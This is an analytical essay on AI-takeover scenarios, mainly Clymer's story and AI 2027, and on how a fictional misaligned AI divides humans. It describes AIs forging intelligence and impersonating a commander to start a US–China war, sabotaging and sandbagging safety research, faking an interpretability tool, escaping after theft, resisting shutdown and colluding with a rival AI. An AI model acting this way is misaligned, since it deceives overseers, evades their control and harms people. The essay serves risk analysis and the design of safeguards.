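# Divide-and-rule in published scenarios of AI takeover

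## What counts as divide-and-rule in a story of AI takeover?

AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting power over humans, is one of the main concerns of AI safety research. Since 2025 several researchers and forecasters have published stories that follow a takeover step by step, and in some the AI wins partly by keeping humans from acting together. The plainest example comes from Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025). U3, an AI that has secretly turned against its makers, sends a false instruction to an assistant in the Chinese leadership's compound. The assistant prepares a memo about an invasion of Taiwan, and a CIA informant picks it up. After several weeks of such clues, the CIA is confident that the invasion will come within three months. Meanwhile, Chinese leaders receive planted messages about an American strike on their AI supply chains. U3 then imitates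 an American commander's voice and orders the first shot. Within two weeks the two countries have used up most of their conventional long-range missiles, which they might otherwise have fired at U3.

### Misaligned AI, takeover and the coalition that could stop it

U3 is a misaligned AI, meaning an AI system whose goals differ from those its developers meant it to have. The goals can differ because a modern AI's behaviour comes from training a large neural network, and developers do not write its goals line by line. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues point out in *AI 2027* (2025) that a company can list goals and rules and train its AI to adopt them, but cannot check whether it did. Their scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, through a series of models from Agent-1 to Agent-5 that become more misaligned. Agent-3 flatters and sometimes lies but has no larger plan.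 Agent-4 knowingly works against the people who run it, and only a system of that kind would set humans against one another on purpose.

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems hold decisive power and humans can no longer correct or remove them. Humans may survive it, as in Clymer's story, where the last people live under glass domes with robot servants. A takeover scenario is a story that describes step by step, sometimes with dates, how such an outcome could come about. Its author is exploring a possibility and may not mean it as a forecast.

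A blocking coalition is a set of states, companies or officials that could stop the AI if its members acted together in time. It can be as small as six people. In *AI 2027*, a joint committee of company and government representatives must respond to signs that Agent-4 is deceiving them. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other. Within a few months, stopping the AI would take far more people, because most senior officials have come to trust it as an adviser. *AI 2027* says December 2027 was probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of keeping control.

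Divide-and-rule means gaining or keeping power by preventing or weakening a coalition of opponents. An event in a takeover story counts as divide-and-rule if it means that a group that could have stopped the AI never forms, breaks up, or wears itself out. In *AI 2027*, the United States and China fail to sign a treaty to pause AI development, so they never form such a group. In Clymer's story, the war wears out the two strongest militaries, and what remains of the human side breaks up when Russia later surrenders to U3 in return for vaccines and crops.

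"Could have stopped" has to be read as a matter of degree. U3 expects to beat the world's militaries even if they haven't been weakened by fighting, and it starts the war only to improve its odds. An AI in that position divides humans as a precaution, and the plot gives no reason to think it would have failed otherwise.

### Four moves

An AI can divide its opponents in four ways, and they differ in what the AI has to bring to the situation.

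Provoking a fight means giving two parties a reason for conflict that they did not have before. U3 has to invent an invasion plan and an attack plan, and make two intelligence services believe them.

An AI has to make up less when it exploits a rift that already exists. In *AI 2027*, the United States and China are racing to build the strongest AI long before OpenBrain's models turn against anyone. In the race ending, the AI cites that competition whenever it wants people to give it a wider role, an argument many officials were already making.

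An AI that recruits one side needs something to offer it. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a loose sequel to *AI 2027*, the American government orders an AI called Agent-4 to be shut down. Agent-4 spreads copies of itself and writes to the leaders of several dozen nations, offering them technical and military help against American dominance. More than a dozen governments reject the American counter-offer and start using Agent-4.

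Discrediting those who warn is different because it usually happens inside one country or company. It separates the people who have noticed the danger from the people with the power to act. When the American government has Agent-4 and a rival model, Elara-3, examine each other, Agent-4 points to whatever looks most suspicious in Elara-3's record, and the human scientists end up with ambiguous results. Sometimes other humans do most of the discrediting. In *AI 2027*, people who refuse on principle to use the newest AI are called luddites, though never by the AI itself, which stays gracious to everyone.

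### Would the humans have acted together anyway?

An AI can benefit from a quarrel between humans without having caused it. The test for divide-and-rule is whether the humans would have acted together if the AI had not made its dividing move. The test keeps the rest of the story fixed, with the AI still misaligned and still gaining power, because humans would have no reason to unite against an AI that did nothing at all.

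The war in Clymer's story fairly clearly counts as divide-and-rule. Before the war, the United States and China compete fiercely but have already agreed not to deploy AI far above human level, except for military and some small-scale research uses. When U3 releases its plague, they arrange an emergency treaty, though they were at war only weeks before. If they could agree then, they could presumably have agreed in peacetime, before they had spent their missiles. U3 also supplies the grounds for war. The president is surprised by the first strike and makes his own decision to press the advantage rather than admit a mistake. But he tells Congress that war was coming anyway because China was about to invade, and U3 had planted that belief.

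The refused treaty in *AI 2027* is a doubtful case of divide-and-rule. In November 2027, China is three months behind. Its leader is frightened by American power and by his own experts' arguments about misalignment, and he offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. Most of the American public favours talks, but OpenBrain's leaders argue that the president should not stop while he is winning, and he agrees.

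On balance, the refusal looks like a human decision that suited the AI. Agent-5, by then OpenBrain's leading model, controls much of the evidence that reaches the oversight committee, and it has been holding out the prospect of a decisive victory over China. But the argument about Chinese competition had already won the committee's 6–4 vote before Agent-5 existed, and *AI 2027* acknowledges that the AI uses the race as an excuse for a wide deployment that "the humans wanted to do anyways." Agent-4 may have affected that vote, because its earlier sabotage of safety research kept the evidence against it circumstantial, and stronger evidence might have changed the result. However, the sabotage hid the truth from the whole committee and did not turn people against each other.

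The difference affects which remedies would work. Better ways to authenticate orders and check intelligence might have prevented U3's war, but they would not have secured the pause treaty, because the president understood the offer and turned it down.

### Deception, and persuading everyone of the same thing

All these plots involve deception, but much of it doesn't divide anyone. Agent-5, for instance, builds a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts. The tool gives accurate results in every test case and then falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless, so everyone who relies on it makes the same mistake. U3's forgeries, by contrast, count as divide-and-rule because each government receives a different lie about the other.

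An AI can also win by uniting people around a falsehood. Late in the race ending of *AI 2027*, after a frightening arms build-up, the United States and China agree to replace both their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which they believe will serve both nations. But the American and Chinese AIs are both misaligned, and Consensus-1 carries out a bargain between them. The humans' cooperation leaves Consensus-1 without a rival. This is close to the opposite of divide-and-rule, even though each of the same AIs had just been warning its own side about the other's weapons.

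### The main scenarios and what their authors claim

Three scenarios give division a large part in the plot.

| Scenario | Author and date | Whom the AI divides | By what means | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* | Clymer, 2025 | The United States and China; later Russia from both | Planted evidence of coming attacks; vaccines and crops in return for surrender | Takeover; 3% of humanity is alive in January 2027 |
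| *AI 2027*, race ending | Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025 | The United States and China; critics and decision-makers at home | The existing AI race as an argument for trusting the AI | Takeover; a biological weapon kills nearly everyone in 2030 |
| *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* | AI Futures Project, 2026 | The United States and its allies from more than a dozen other states | Offers of help to states that fear American dominance | No takeover; a deal leaves humans the Earth and a quarter of space |

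These scenarios have a precursor in a 2020 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, on the Spanish and Portuguese conquests as precedents for an AI takeover. The essay is about history and contains no AI scenario, but Clymer draws the same comparison when he likens the two warring powers to peoples whom the conquistadors turned against each other.

The authors make different claims for their work. Clymer calls his story his "worst nightmare" and says it is not a prediction, though he finds it disturbingly plausible. He does not expect AI to progress so fast or be so hard to control. The war in his story begins in July 2026, a date that has already passed. Halfway through, he admits that he is 22, has not seriously studied biology since high school, and is probably "wildly off" about what a superintelligence would do.

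Kokotajlo and colleagues have a more ambitious goal, predictive accuracy, and offer their scenario as a best guess. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (games in which people play governments, companies and AIs through an imagined crisis) and on comments from more than 100 people. They also call the task impossible, and have since added a note that 2027 was only their single most likely year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Just before the committee's vote, they warn that they are now guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans, which they compare to predicting the chess moves of a much better player. The refused treaty and the arms scare both come after that warning, so they are less confident in the passages that matter most for divide-and-rule.

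The AI Futures Project's scenario is signed by Steven, who presents its events as what he thinks is most likely. In a comment on it, Kokotajlo says the pace is a bit too fast and the treaty a bit too optimistic, but that such things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises. The ending is a weaker guide to what Steven expects than the rest, because he also thinks it plausible that the deal collapses and the AIs attempt a takeover in the middle of a world war. He chose the peaceful branch largely because it was easier to model.

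### What a scenario can and cannot show

A good scenario shows how each step towards an outcome follows from the one before, given what the author assumes about the AI and about people. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, told Daniel Filan (2026), in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that many people had talked of some sort of takeover without working out what it would look like. Once somebody does, readers can point to a step they think fails. For example, U3's war depends on breaking into military communications and reciting valid authentication codes, so a reader who thinks this is impossible can object to that step. *The future of AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), similarly presents five contrasting futures, chosen partly for their variety so that policymakers could test their plans against all of them.

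A scenario cannot show how likely its path is. Adding detail makes a story easier to believe but less probable. If a plot needs five steps and each has an 80% chance given the ones before, the whole plot has about a one in three chance. Lifland told Filan that, as he recalled, the team gave its AI's particular goals perhaps a 10% or 20% chance, and chose them because the story needed some definite goals. The low odds of one path do not make takeover itself unlikely, since other paths may also lead to it.

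An author also can't fix the problem by writing down the most likely event at every point. Lifland's example is a shock with a 3% chance each month. The best guess for any single month is that no shock happens, but the chance of at least one over two years is about 52%, so a story built from best guesses is too calm.

Failed drafts also provide a little evidence. The *AI 2027* team tried to write a happy ending that did not depend on solving the safety problem within two or three months, but Lifland said they had trouble writing one that seemed realistic. Steven tried endings without Consensus-1, or with a version of it that served many nations, and ran into problems each time. He says he does not know whether this reflects the world or the limits of his own imagination, and that uncertainty seems appropriate.

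Readers who share the authors' worries still expect events to go differently. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a response from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Max Harms expects a more chaotic world with worse information security and less of a public awakening, and he finds the hopeful ending full of "wildly optimistic miracles."

Agreement among the three scenarios is not strong evidence either, because their authors did not work independently. Clymer thanks Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, another co-author of *AI 2027*, for conversations that inspired his story. Kokotajlo and Lifland were heavily involved in choosing the events of the AI Futures Project's scenario, and Steven says he took the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*.

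## How could an AI trick two states into war?

Clymer's story contains the most detailed published account of an AI provoking a war between two states. Much of the plot depends on ordinary matters, such as how analysts weigh their sources and how an officer checks an order, so readers can judge whether it is plausible without knowing what a superintelligence could do. Clymer dates the first strike to July 2026 but its aftermath to June, so only the order of events is reliable.

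### Getting inside both governments

U3 gets into foreign networks by letting spies steal it. Intelligence services in Israel, Russia, China, Iran and North Korea all want the software of OpenEye, the American company that built U3. Israel's Mossad has already taken some earlier models, but U3 guards OpenEye's systems and has prevented its own theft. When it is ready, Clymer writes, it secretly stops guarding them and passes a compressed copy of itself to a Mossad informant inside the company. Within months, copies are running in Israeli, Chinese and Russian data centres, where U3 works patiently until its new owners trust it. By the time the war plot begins, U3 can listen to the same Chinese conversations as the CIA's analysts.

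A careful intelligence service would suspect a trap and keep a stolen model on isolated computers, but not all the spies in Clymer's story do this. Russian hackers test U3 on a hastily built cloud server, and it escapes from there onto the internet. Clymer doesn't explain how U3 gets from a data centre into the messages of China's leadership or the communications of the American navy, even though the rest of the plot depends on that access.

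The access could also make the forgeries harder to catch. OpenEye's defence arm works with about thirty small teams across American agencies and contractors. If the CIA asks one of OpenEye's systems whether a memo looks genuine, the answer may come from U3. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a milder form of this danger, in which decision-makers don't recognise the limits of their AI systems and rely on them too much in a crisis.

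### Planting the evidence

U3 forges intelligence and plants it for a government's own analysts to find and believe. The memo about Taiwan shows why this is hard to detect. The assistant who writes it believes that a senior party member needs it. Only the message that prompted the memo is false, so the CIA could question its informant for days without catching her in a lie.

Analysts usually guard against one bad source by looking for others. U3 supplies those too, through hacked government messaging apps and Chinese aides it has blackmailed. To use invented numbers, suppose an analyst initially puts the chance of an invasion at 2%, and each clue is three times as likely to turn up if China is planning one as if it is not. Five independent clues would multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, and raise the probability to about 83%. If one forger produced all five, they might be worth little more than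 a single clue, which would raise it only to about 6%. The analyst's conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether the CIA considers that one intruder could be behind all the evidence.

The plan depends on people who could expose it. The assistant might ask the senior party member about the memo and learn that he never requested it, or a blackmailed aide might confess. Either would alert Chinese security officers, though the CIA might never hear of it.

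Physical evidence is harder to fake. An invasion of Taiwan would need ships, fuel and troops along the Chinese coast, and satellites belonging to several governments and companies would show them. The three-month warning helps U3 at first, since the preparations might not be visible yet. But as the date approached, the lack of a visible buildup should have made the CIA less confident. Taiwan and Japan would also be watching the coast, so U3 would have to fool them too or count on Washington to ignore them.

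U3's lie to China partly solves this problem. Chinese leaders are surprised by the planted warning of a strike on their AI supply chains but find it believable, because the US has increased its forces in the Pacific and its munitions production over the past month. Clymer doesn't explain this buildup, but the likely reason is the CIA's warning about Taiwan. So U3's lie to Washington has produced real evidence for its lie to Beijing. If China then moves its forces to prepare for the strike, satellites will photograph the movements, and the CIA will have real evidence too. U3 has to forge less evidence as the crisis goes on, because each government's precautions alarm the other.

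Officials have believed much cruder forgeries. In 2016 a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it interfered in Syria. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, recounts that Pakistan's defence minister responded on Twitter by warning Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry said the report was false. Governments can also spread such lies. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) cites Polina Sinovets's argument that Russia's disinformation about a "dirty bomb" risked a war with NATO in October 2022.

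Israel could correct the AWD News story because it was public. In Clymer's plot, China never gets a chance to deny the invasion plan, because the CIA would not show a rival what its informant had taken. A denial would also have proved little, since a government planning a surprise attack would deny it too.

### The order to fire

Both governments now expect an attack, but neither has decided to start one. So U3 calls an American warship off Taiwan, imitating the commander's voice. It says that Chinese amphibious boats are heading for Taiwan and orders a strike on a Chinese ground base before the base can hit the ship. The officer who answers confirms that the authentication codes match and approves the strike.

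Imitating a leader's voice would be the easy part of such a trick. Byman, Gao and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Deepfakes and International Conflict* that nearly anyone in a conflict could already generate realistic audio and video of an opponent's political and military leaders. Someone has since imitated the voice of the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, to try to get information from his counterparts, according to an article on deepfakes and nuclear weapons by Muhammad Ali Baig, a researcher in Islamabad. A fake President Zelensky has told Ukrainian troops to surrender, and a fake President Putin has declared martial law on hacked Russian channels. According to Uttryck Magazine (2025), some Russians followed the evacuation orders in the Putin broadcast. But viewers of a broadcast have no codes to check it against, as a military might.

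Armed forces use authentication codes because a familiar voice is weak proof of who is speaking. U3 therefore needs valid codes as well as access to the channel. Clymer says only that human hackers had occasionally broken into such channels and that doing so is easy for U3.

An officer ordered to fire on Chinese territory has good reason to confirm the order by another route, such as the fleet's headquarters or a neighbouring ship, even if its codes are valid. Radar might also show whether any boats were crossing. This is probably the weakest step in the plot. U3 tries to prevent a second check by telling the officer that he is about to come under attack. His superiors have presumably been preparing for an invasion for weeks, so he has little reason to find the call strange.

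A failed call would be risky for U3. If the officer rang headquarters, the navy would learn that somebody could imitate a commander's voice and had working codes, and analysts might start to doubt the rest of their evidence. But both would probably suspect China first, so even a failed forgery could bring the war closer. U3 has prepared a similar excuse at OpenEye, where it has laid a false trail to blame an outside hacker if anyone finds its tampering.

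### Why nobody calls it off

After the strike, the president could still tell China it was a mistake, but he won't admit that to American voters. Congress rushes to authorise force, despite confusion and suspicion about what happened.

Not every leader would behave like this. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, but President Clinton apologised and the two countries did not go to war. So the plot depends on who is president and how he judges the politics, and U3 can influence these things but not decide them.

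The forgeries make an apology less likely to work. The president thinks war is coming anyway, so he sees little chance of preserving peace. Chinese leaders have been expecting an American first strike, so they would have little reason to believe that this strike was an accident. In the story, they destroy the ship that fired without waiting for an explanation, and the other American vessels flee east.

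The war then makes the false warning to China come true. American strikes destroy Chinese data centres, much as the planted messages predicted, while Chinese missiles fly towards Hawaii, Guam, Alaska and California. Each government now has ample real evidence that the other is an enemy.

U3's plan is for the fighting to grow into a full nuclear war, but this part fails. National security officials are suspicious of how the war began, and a nuclear exchange looks less and less likely, so U3 moves on to the next stage and releases its pathogens. Because there was no full nuclear war, the United States and China still have their nuclear missiles, and they fire some at Russian cities after Russia surrenders to U3.

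The officials' suspicion is believable, but it should probably have come sooner. The real commander would deny making the call as soon as anyone asked him, and investigators would then know that somebody had forged the order. Clymer's scenario requires officials to be suspicious enough to avoid nuclear war but not enough to stop the conventional one. That could happen, because leaders already losing ships and bases have reasons to keep fighting however the war began, but it leaves U3 little room for error.

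Nuclear weapons may also be harder to set off by forgery. A Coda Story article on deepfakes and military communications describes an underground missile crew of two, who need the correct codes and must both act before the missile can launch. To cause a launch, an AI would have to fool more people than the one officer at sea, and they would know what was at stake.

It isn't obvious that U3 should want a nuclear war, because much of its computation runs in OpenEye's data centres, which would burn or lose power. But in Clymer's scenario, U3 also has hidden bases on every major continent, with their own batteries and AI hardware. An AI without such bases would risk its own survival by starting a nuclear war.

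### Catalytic war

Long before people worried about AI, strategists used the term "catalytic war" for a war that a third party starts between two other powers, as a catalyst sets off a reaction between two chemicals. During the Cold War, the concern was that someone might start one between two nuclear powers.

Many considered the idea unworkable, according to Johnson (2021), in *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*. The plotter would have needed one superpower to blame the other for an attack, and both to act before they found out the truth. If they did find out, the plotter could expect retaliation from both.

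James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, argues that setting off a chain of retaliation between nuclear states is fast becoming a more accessible and plausible option for a non-state group than acquiring a nuclear weapon or building a crude one. He attributes this to new technology and a better understanding of human psychology. But obtaining a nuclear weapon is extremely difficult, so a catalytic war could be the easier option and still be unlikely.

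*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) comes closer to Clymer's plot because it also deals with conventional war. In its scenario, a third party sees tension rising between two nuclear-armed adversaries and provokes a crisis, expecting to benefit if they fight each other. If the two are already in a limited war, the third party could hack one side's autonomous weapons and attack targets that side had left alone. Intense fighting would help the intruder stay anonymous. This method avoids the weakest step in U3's plan because a hijacked weapon has no officer aboard who might call headquarters.

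Other writers focus on what leaders see and believe in a crisis. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Lin presents three hypothetical scenarios in which AI contaminates intelligence and disrupts the signals that nuclear states use to show their intentions. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) suggests that AI disinformation could hide who carried out an attack. It also warns that covert AI operations could turn a minor crisis into a major war without the intermediate steps that normally give leaders time to ask questions.

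In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it was a false alarm and did not pass the warning on. *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Dumbacher, 2025) uses this case as an example. Detector Media's *Deepfakes and the Nuclear Threat* summarises Dumbacher's concern that automated warning systems and convincing fakes could together lead to a fatal mistake at such a moment. Petrov had one system's report to doubt, whereas an AI in U3's position would make sure that the alarm came after weeks of other evidence pointing the same way.

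Johnson writes about third parties and non-state groups, whereas in Clymer's scenario the third party is the AI itself, U3. A state that tricked two superpowers into war would risk its own cities, but U3 doesn't face this obstacle because it governs no territory at that point and has copies in several countries. It can also work inside both governments at once, which would be very hard for a state or a terrorist group.

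*Terminator 2* (1991) has a simpler version of the plot. Skynet, an American military AI, fires missiles at Russia after its operators try to shut it down, because it knows that the Russian counterattack will destroy its enemies at home. Skynet already controls the missiles, so it doesn't need to forge a memo or imitate a commander. It only needs Russia to respond as it would to an attack ordered by humans. U3 starts with less control over weapons, so it must deceive far more people. *In the AI age, the world must work together* (Johnson, 2021) names Skynet as the most prominent of the exaggerated depictions that it blames for misconceptions about military AI.

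### Would the US–China channel for AI incidents help?

A direct line between the two governments is an obvious safeguard. In September 2026, after President Trump and President Xi met in Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese government writes "AI". Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

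Arab48's *Washington and Beijing Open a Contact Channel for "Superintelligence" Incidents* (2026) reports that the White House did not say which agencies would run the AI channel, how it would work or which incidents would justify using it. Before the summit, officials had discussed out-of-control AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. The experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the channel to cover similar events. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other online systems in either country. He says each government would first have to make its AI companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on when to tell each other.

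The channel was still unfinished in November. About a week before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were establishing it, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Trump and Xi promised more cooperation on AI at the summit but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Neither government appears to have said since then that the channel is working.

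Even a working channel would probably have missed the early part of U3's plot. The channel is meant for reporting AI incidents, but the CIA believes it has found a Chinese war plan. China might notice that someone had broken into its officials' messaging apps, but it would be more likely to suspect American spies than a runaway AI, because U3 is an American product and OpenEye's own teams hack foreign governments' computers. Beijing would also be reluctant to tell Washington which intrusions it could detect. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information, and few things would be more sensitive than a breach of the leadership's communications.

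The channel might have been more useful if the two governments had used it before the crisis to exchange reports of AI agents breaking into networks and falsifying records. Analysts on both sides would then have had a reason to ask whether an AI had planted the evidence. Governments could already report, for example, that in July 2026 nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. However, a government can report only the incidents it knows about, and U3 controls what OpenEye sees.

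After the first strike, a hotline between the two militaries would matter more than the AI channel. American officers could use it to tell their Chinese counterparts that nobody in Washington had ordered the attack. But the president in Clymer's scenario might not let them, and Chinese leaders might not believe them. U3 could imitate a voice on the hotline as easily as on a call to a ship, so both sides would need a way to confirm messages outside the networks it controls, perhaps through diplomats who meet in person. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) says AI disinformation is somewhat likely to make crises harder to calm. It adds that AI tools for communication and early warning could offset or even reverse this effect if governments deploy them in time.

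According to Bessent's account in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Trump and Xi also reached an understanding in Shenzhen that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included it. The first strike in Clymer's story would have satisfied this rule, because a human officer checked the codes and approved it. Requiring confirmation of any such order by a second, separate route would have been a better defence, provided U3 did not also control that route.

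## How could an AI gain from a rivalry without starting a war?

Unlike U3, the AIs in the race ending of *AI 2027* never start a war. Because the United States and China are competing, people keep giving the AIs more power, first over OpenBrain's computer security and later over weapons factories.

### The race before Agent-4

In mid-2026, China is about six months behind OpenBrain. Its leader has long distrusted software companies, but hawks in the Communist Party persuade him to nationalise AI research, and a developer called DeepCent ends up leading the merged effort. Party members discuss blockading or invading Taiwan, where most of America's AI chips come from. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The American president retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

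The plot depends heavily on this theft. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, the stolen weights keep China nearly level with the United States, and an arms race follows. By August 2027, DeepCent is two months behind, although China has only about 10% of the world's AI computing power and American companies have 70%. If OpenBrain had guarded Agent-2 better, the American lead would probably have been longer and a pause would have meant giving up less.

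In August, the White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres. Diplomats also outline an arms control treaty for AI, but officials would rather extend the American lead. China is losing the race and would like a treaty, but the United States rejects its approaches. OpenBrain's best model is still Agent-3, which isn't working against anyone, so the rejection comes before the United States has an AI that would gain from it.

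### What the committee had to weigh

Agent-4 arrives in September. It is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies of it make about a year of algorithmic progress every week. OpenBrain also puts it in charge of the company's cybersecurity, partly out of fear of Chinese infiltration. The rivalry has therefore helped put Agent-4 in control of some of the systems that would have to contain it.

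The evidence against Agent-4 comes from two kinds of test. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety research. Noise should make a model worse, so Agent-4 has probably been putting some of its ability into doing that work badly. Probes that look inside the network for signs of deception also keep going off, sometimes while Agent-4 is busy with something unrelated. But the probes are known for false alarms, and researchers see odd results all the time.

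The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4, go back to Agent-3 and use it to design a model that people can understand. Its opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. They see two ways to slow down without losing the lead, both of which seem extreme to them. The government could sabotage the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiate a last-minute treaty.

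A committee member is in effect comparing two risks. Let *t* be the amount by which a pause would reduce the chance of an AI takeover, and *c* the amount by which it would raise the chance that China wins the race. If she puts the cost of a takeover at *T* and the cost of a Chinese victory at *C*, she should vote to pause when

*t* × *T* > *c* × *C*.

Suppose a voter thinks a pause would cut the risk of an AI takeover by 10 percentage points but raise the chance of a Chinese victory by 40 points. (The scenario gives no such figures.) She should vote to pause only if she thinks a takeover would be more than four times as bad as a Chinese victory. Someone who expects a takeover to kill everyone might well think that, but someone who doubts the evidence will think a pause cuts the risk by far less than 10 points.

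Agent-4 has pushed *t* down by sabotaging safety research, which kept the evidence weak. It has had much less influence on *c*, which depends more on Chinese spies and the short American lead. There is also a good reason for *t* to be small regardless of Agent-4, because if OpenBrain stopped alone, DeepCent would carry on with a model that might be just as misaligned.

The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. If two of the six had voted the other way, the committee would have stopped using it. In the other ending, public pressure and the members' own fears reverse the result.

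Agent-4 loses little by being caught. In their *Footnotes* to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest that a misaligned AI discovered during a race might not suffer much, because the company would be in a hurry and might apply its new safety techniques badly. They give this as a reason an AI might risk escaping from its data centre. Agent-4 benefits from the company's hurry without escaping. OpenBrain edits the document that sets out its AI's goals and rules, does a little retraining, and the warning signs go away.

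### China offers to stop

In November, OpenBrain deploys Agent-5, which Agent-4 has secretly designed to serve its own interests. Agent-5 shows the committee prototypes of what it could do with more freedom. It could improve power plants and invent profitable products, and with the military's help it could carry out untraceable cyberattacks on China and win the arms race outright. The committee is jubilant and gives Agent-5 more autonomy in these areas, though the monitoring system stays in place.

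DeepCent is now three months behind, and China's leader offers large concessions for a treaty under which both countries would pause. He fears misalignment, and he also fears that the United States could soon use its AI to bring down his government.

His offer should have removed the argument that decided the October vote. Committee members had worried that DeepCent would overtake OpenBrain during a pause, but now DeepCent would have to pause too. In the inequality above, *c* would shrink to roughly the chance that China cheats and gets away with it, and *t* would grow because both countries' AIs would stop advancing. The president still refuses, because OpenBrain's leaders tell him he is winning.

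The United States keeps racing in October because it might lose if it paused, and in November because it expects to win. A country with a narrow lead can nearly always give one of these reasons, and an AI that wants the race to continue can support whichever is more convincing at the time.

Diplomats in the slowdown ending consider several ways to verify such a treaty. The simplest is to switch off the AI chips and send inspectors to confirm it. Each country would assume that the other had hidden a few chips, but a secret cluster with 5% of the former computing power could do research at only about 5% of the former speed. Over time, though, the country better at smuggling and spying would gain an advantage. A less disruptive method would leave the chips running and attach tamper-resistant devices that report what the chips are doing.

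The AIs advising the diplomats think a fairly aggressive version could work if each country helped to design and supervise the other's devices and allowed regular inspections. In the race ending, a treaty would have had to rely on a similar arrangement, and Agent-5 would have been eager to help design it. Shutting down the chips completely would therefore have been safer, since it needs no clever technology and would also have stopped Agent-5.

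### Weapons, robots and a false peace

By the end of 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt an open coup, but humans could still switch it off if they tried, and they have nuclear weapons and more physical power. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that Agent-5 cares much more about reliability than speed, because waiting a few years would reduce the space it could eventually settle by only a tiny fraction. It can therefore wait until it has machines of its own.

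Over the following months, Agent-5 gets those machines through the rivalry. It convinces the American military that China is using DeepCent's models to build new drones, robots, missiles and interceptors, and that AI could help China carry out a nuclear first strike. It promises weapons that can resist anything China produces within a few months. The generals don't like taking humans out of the loop, but they speed up Agent-5's deployment throughout the armed forces and the arms industry.

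Some of the weapons the AI might offer are suited to attack. Kokotajlo and Lifland list thousands of undersea drones that would follow enemy nuclear submarines and could attack them all at once, which would destroy China's ability to retaliate after a nuclear strike. They also list small exploding drones that spies could smuggle to within a few kilometres of Chinese data centres and bases. If China learned of either, it would have good reason to believe the worst about American intentions.

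The American and Chinese AIs each warn their own government that the other country is arming. Both warnings can be true, because each country is arming in response to its own AI's warning. The two AIs have already agreed in secret to support each other against humans, so they probably have less to fear from these weapons than the generals do. If American and Chinese officials compared the advice they were getting, they might notice that both AIs recommend more weapons and less human control over them.

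To build the weapons quickly, both governments set up special economic zones where the usual regulations don't apply and AI does the planning. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs to AI move there for very high salaries. Agent-5 directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses, giving instructions as detailed as how to build a factory. Some factories make weapons and some make consumer goods, but most of the new capacity is used to build more capacity. By the end of 2028 the zones are producing a million robots a month. On its own, this robot economy would double about once a year, and trade with the human economy makes it grow faster.

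In 2029, both countries have insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers without being noticed, and bird-sized drones to hunt the insect-sized ones. They also have new nuclear missiles and new defences against them. The rest of the world is horrified. After a long debate in which AIs assist both governments, the two countries agree to stop the build-up and use AI for everyone's benefit.

The AIs themselves propose the central term of the agreement, that Consensus-1 should replace them both. The plan appeals to the two governments because neither has to trust the other. They replace their chips under international monitoring, and a government that backed out with the work 30% complete would have to fight the converted 30% of its own infrastructure as well as all of its opponent's. But the monitors can confirm only that the chips run Consensus-1. The old AIs helped design it, and no human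 can check whose interests it serves.

Peace suits the AIs because a war would have made them fight each other. It also lets the factories spread. Countries around the world are easily persuaded to open zones of their own, since the early investors are now trillionaires. Diseases and poverty largely disappear, which makes people trust Consensus-1 more. By early 2030, the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean, and Consensus-1 gets permission to build on land where people live. Three months later, still without a war between the United States and China, Consensus-1 decides that people are too much of an obstacle and releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities.

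### How much of the division is the AI's work?

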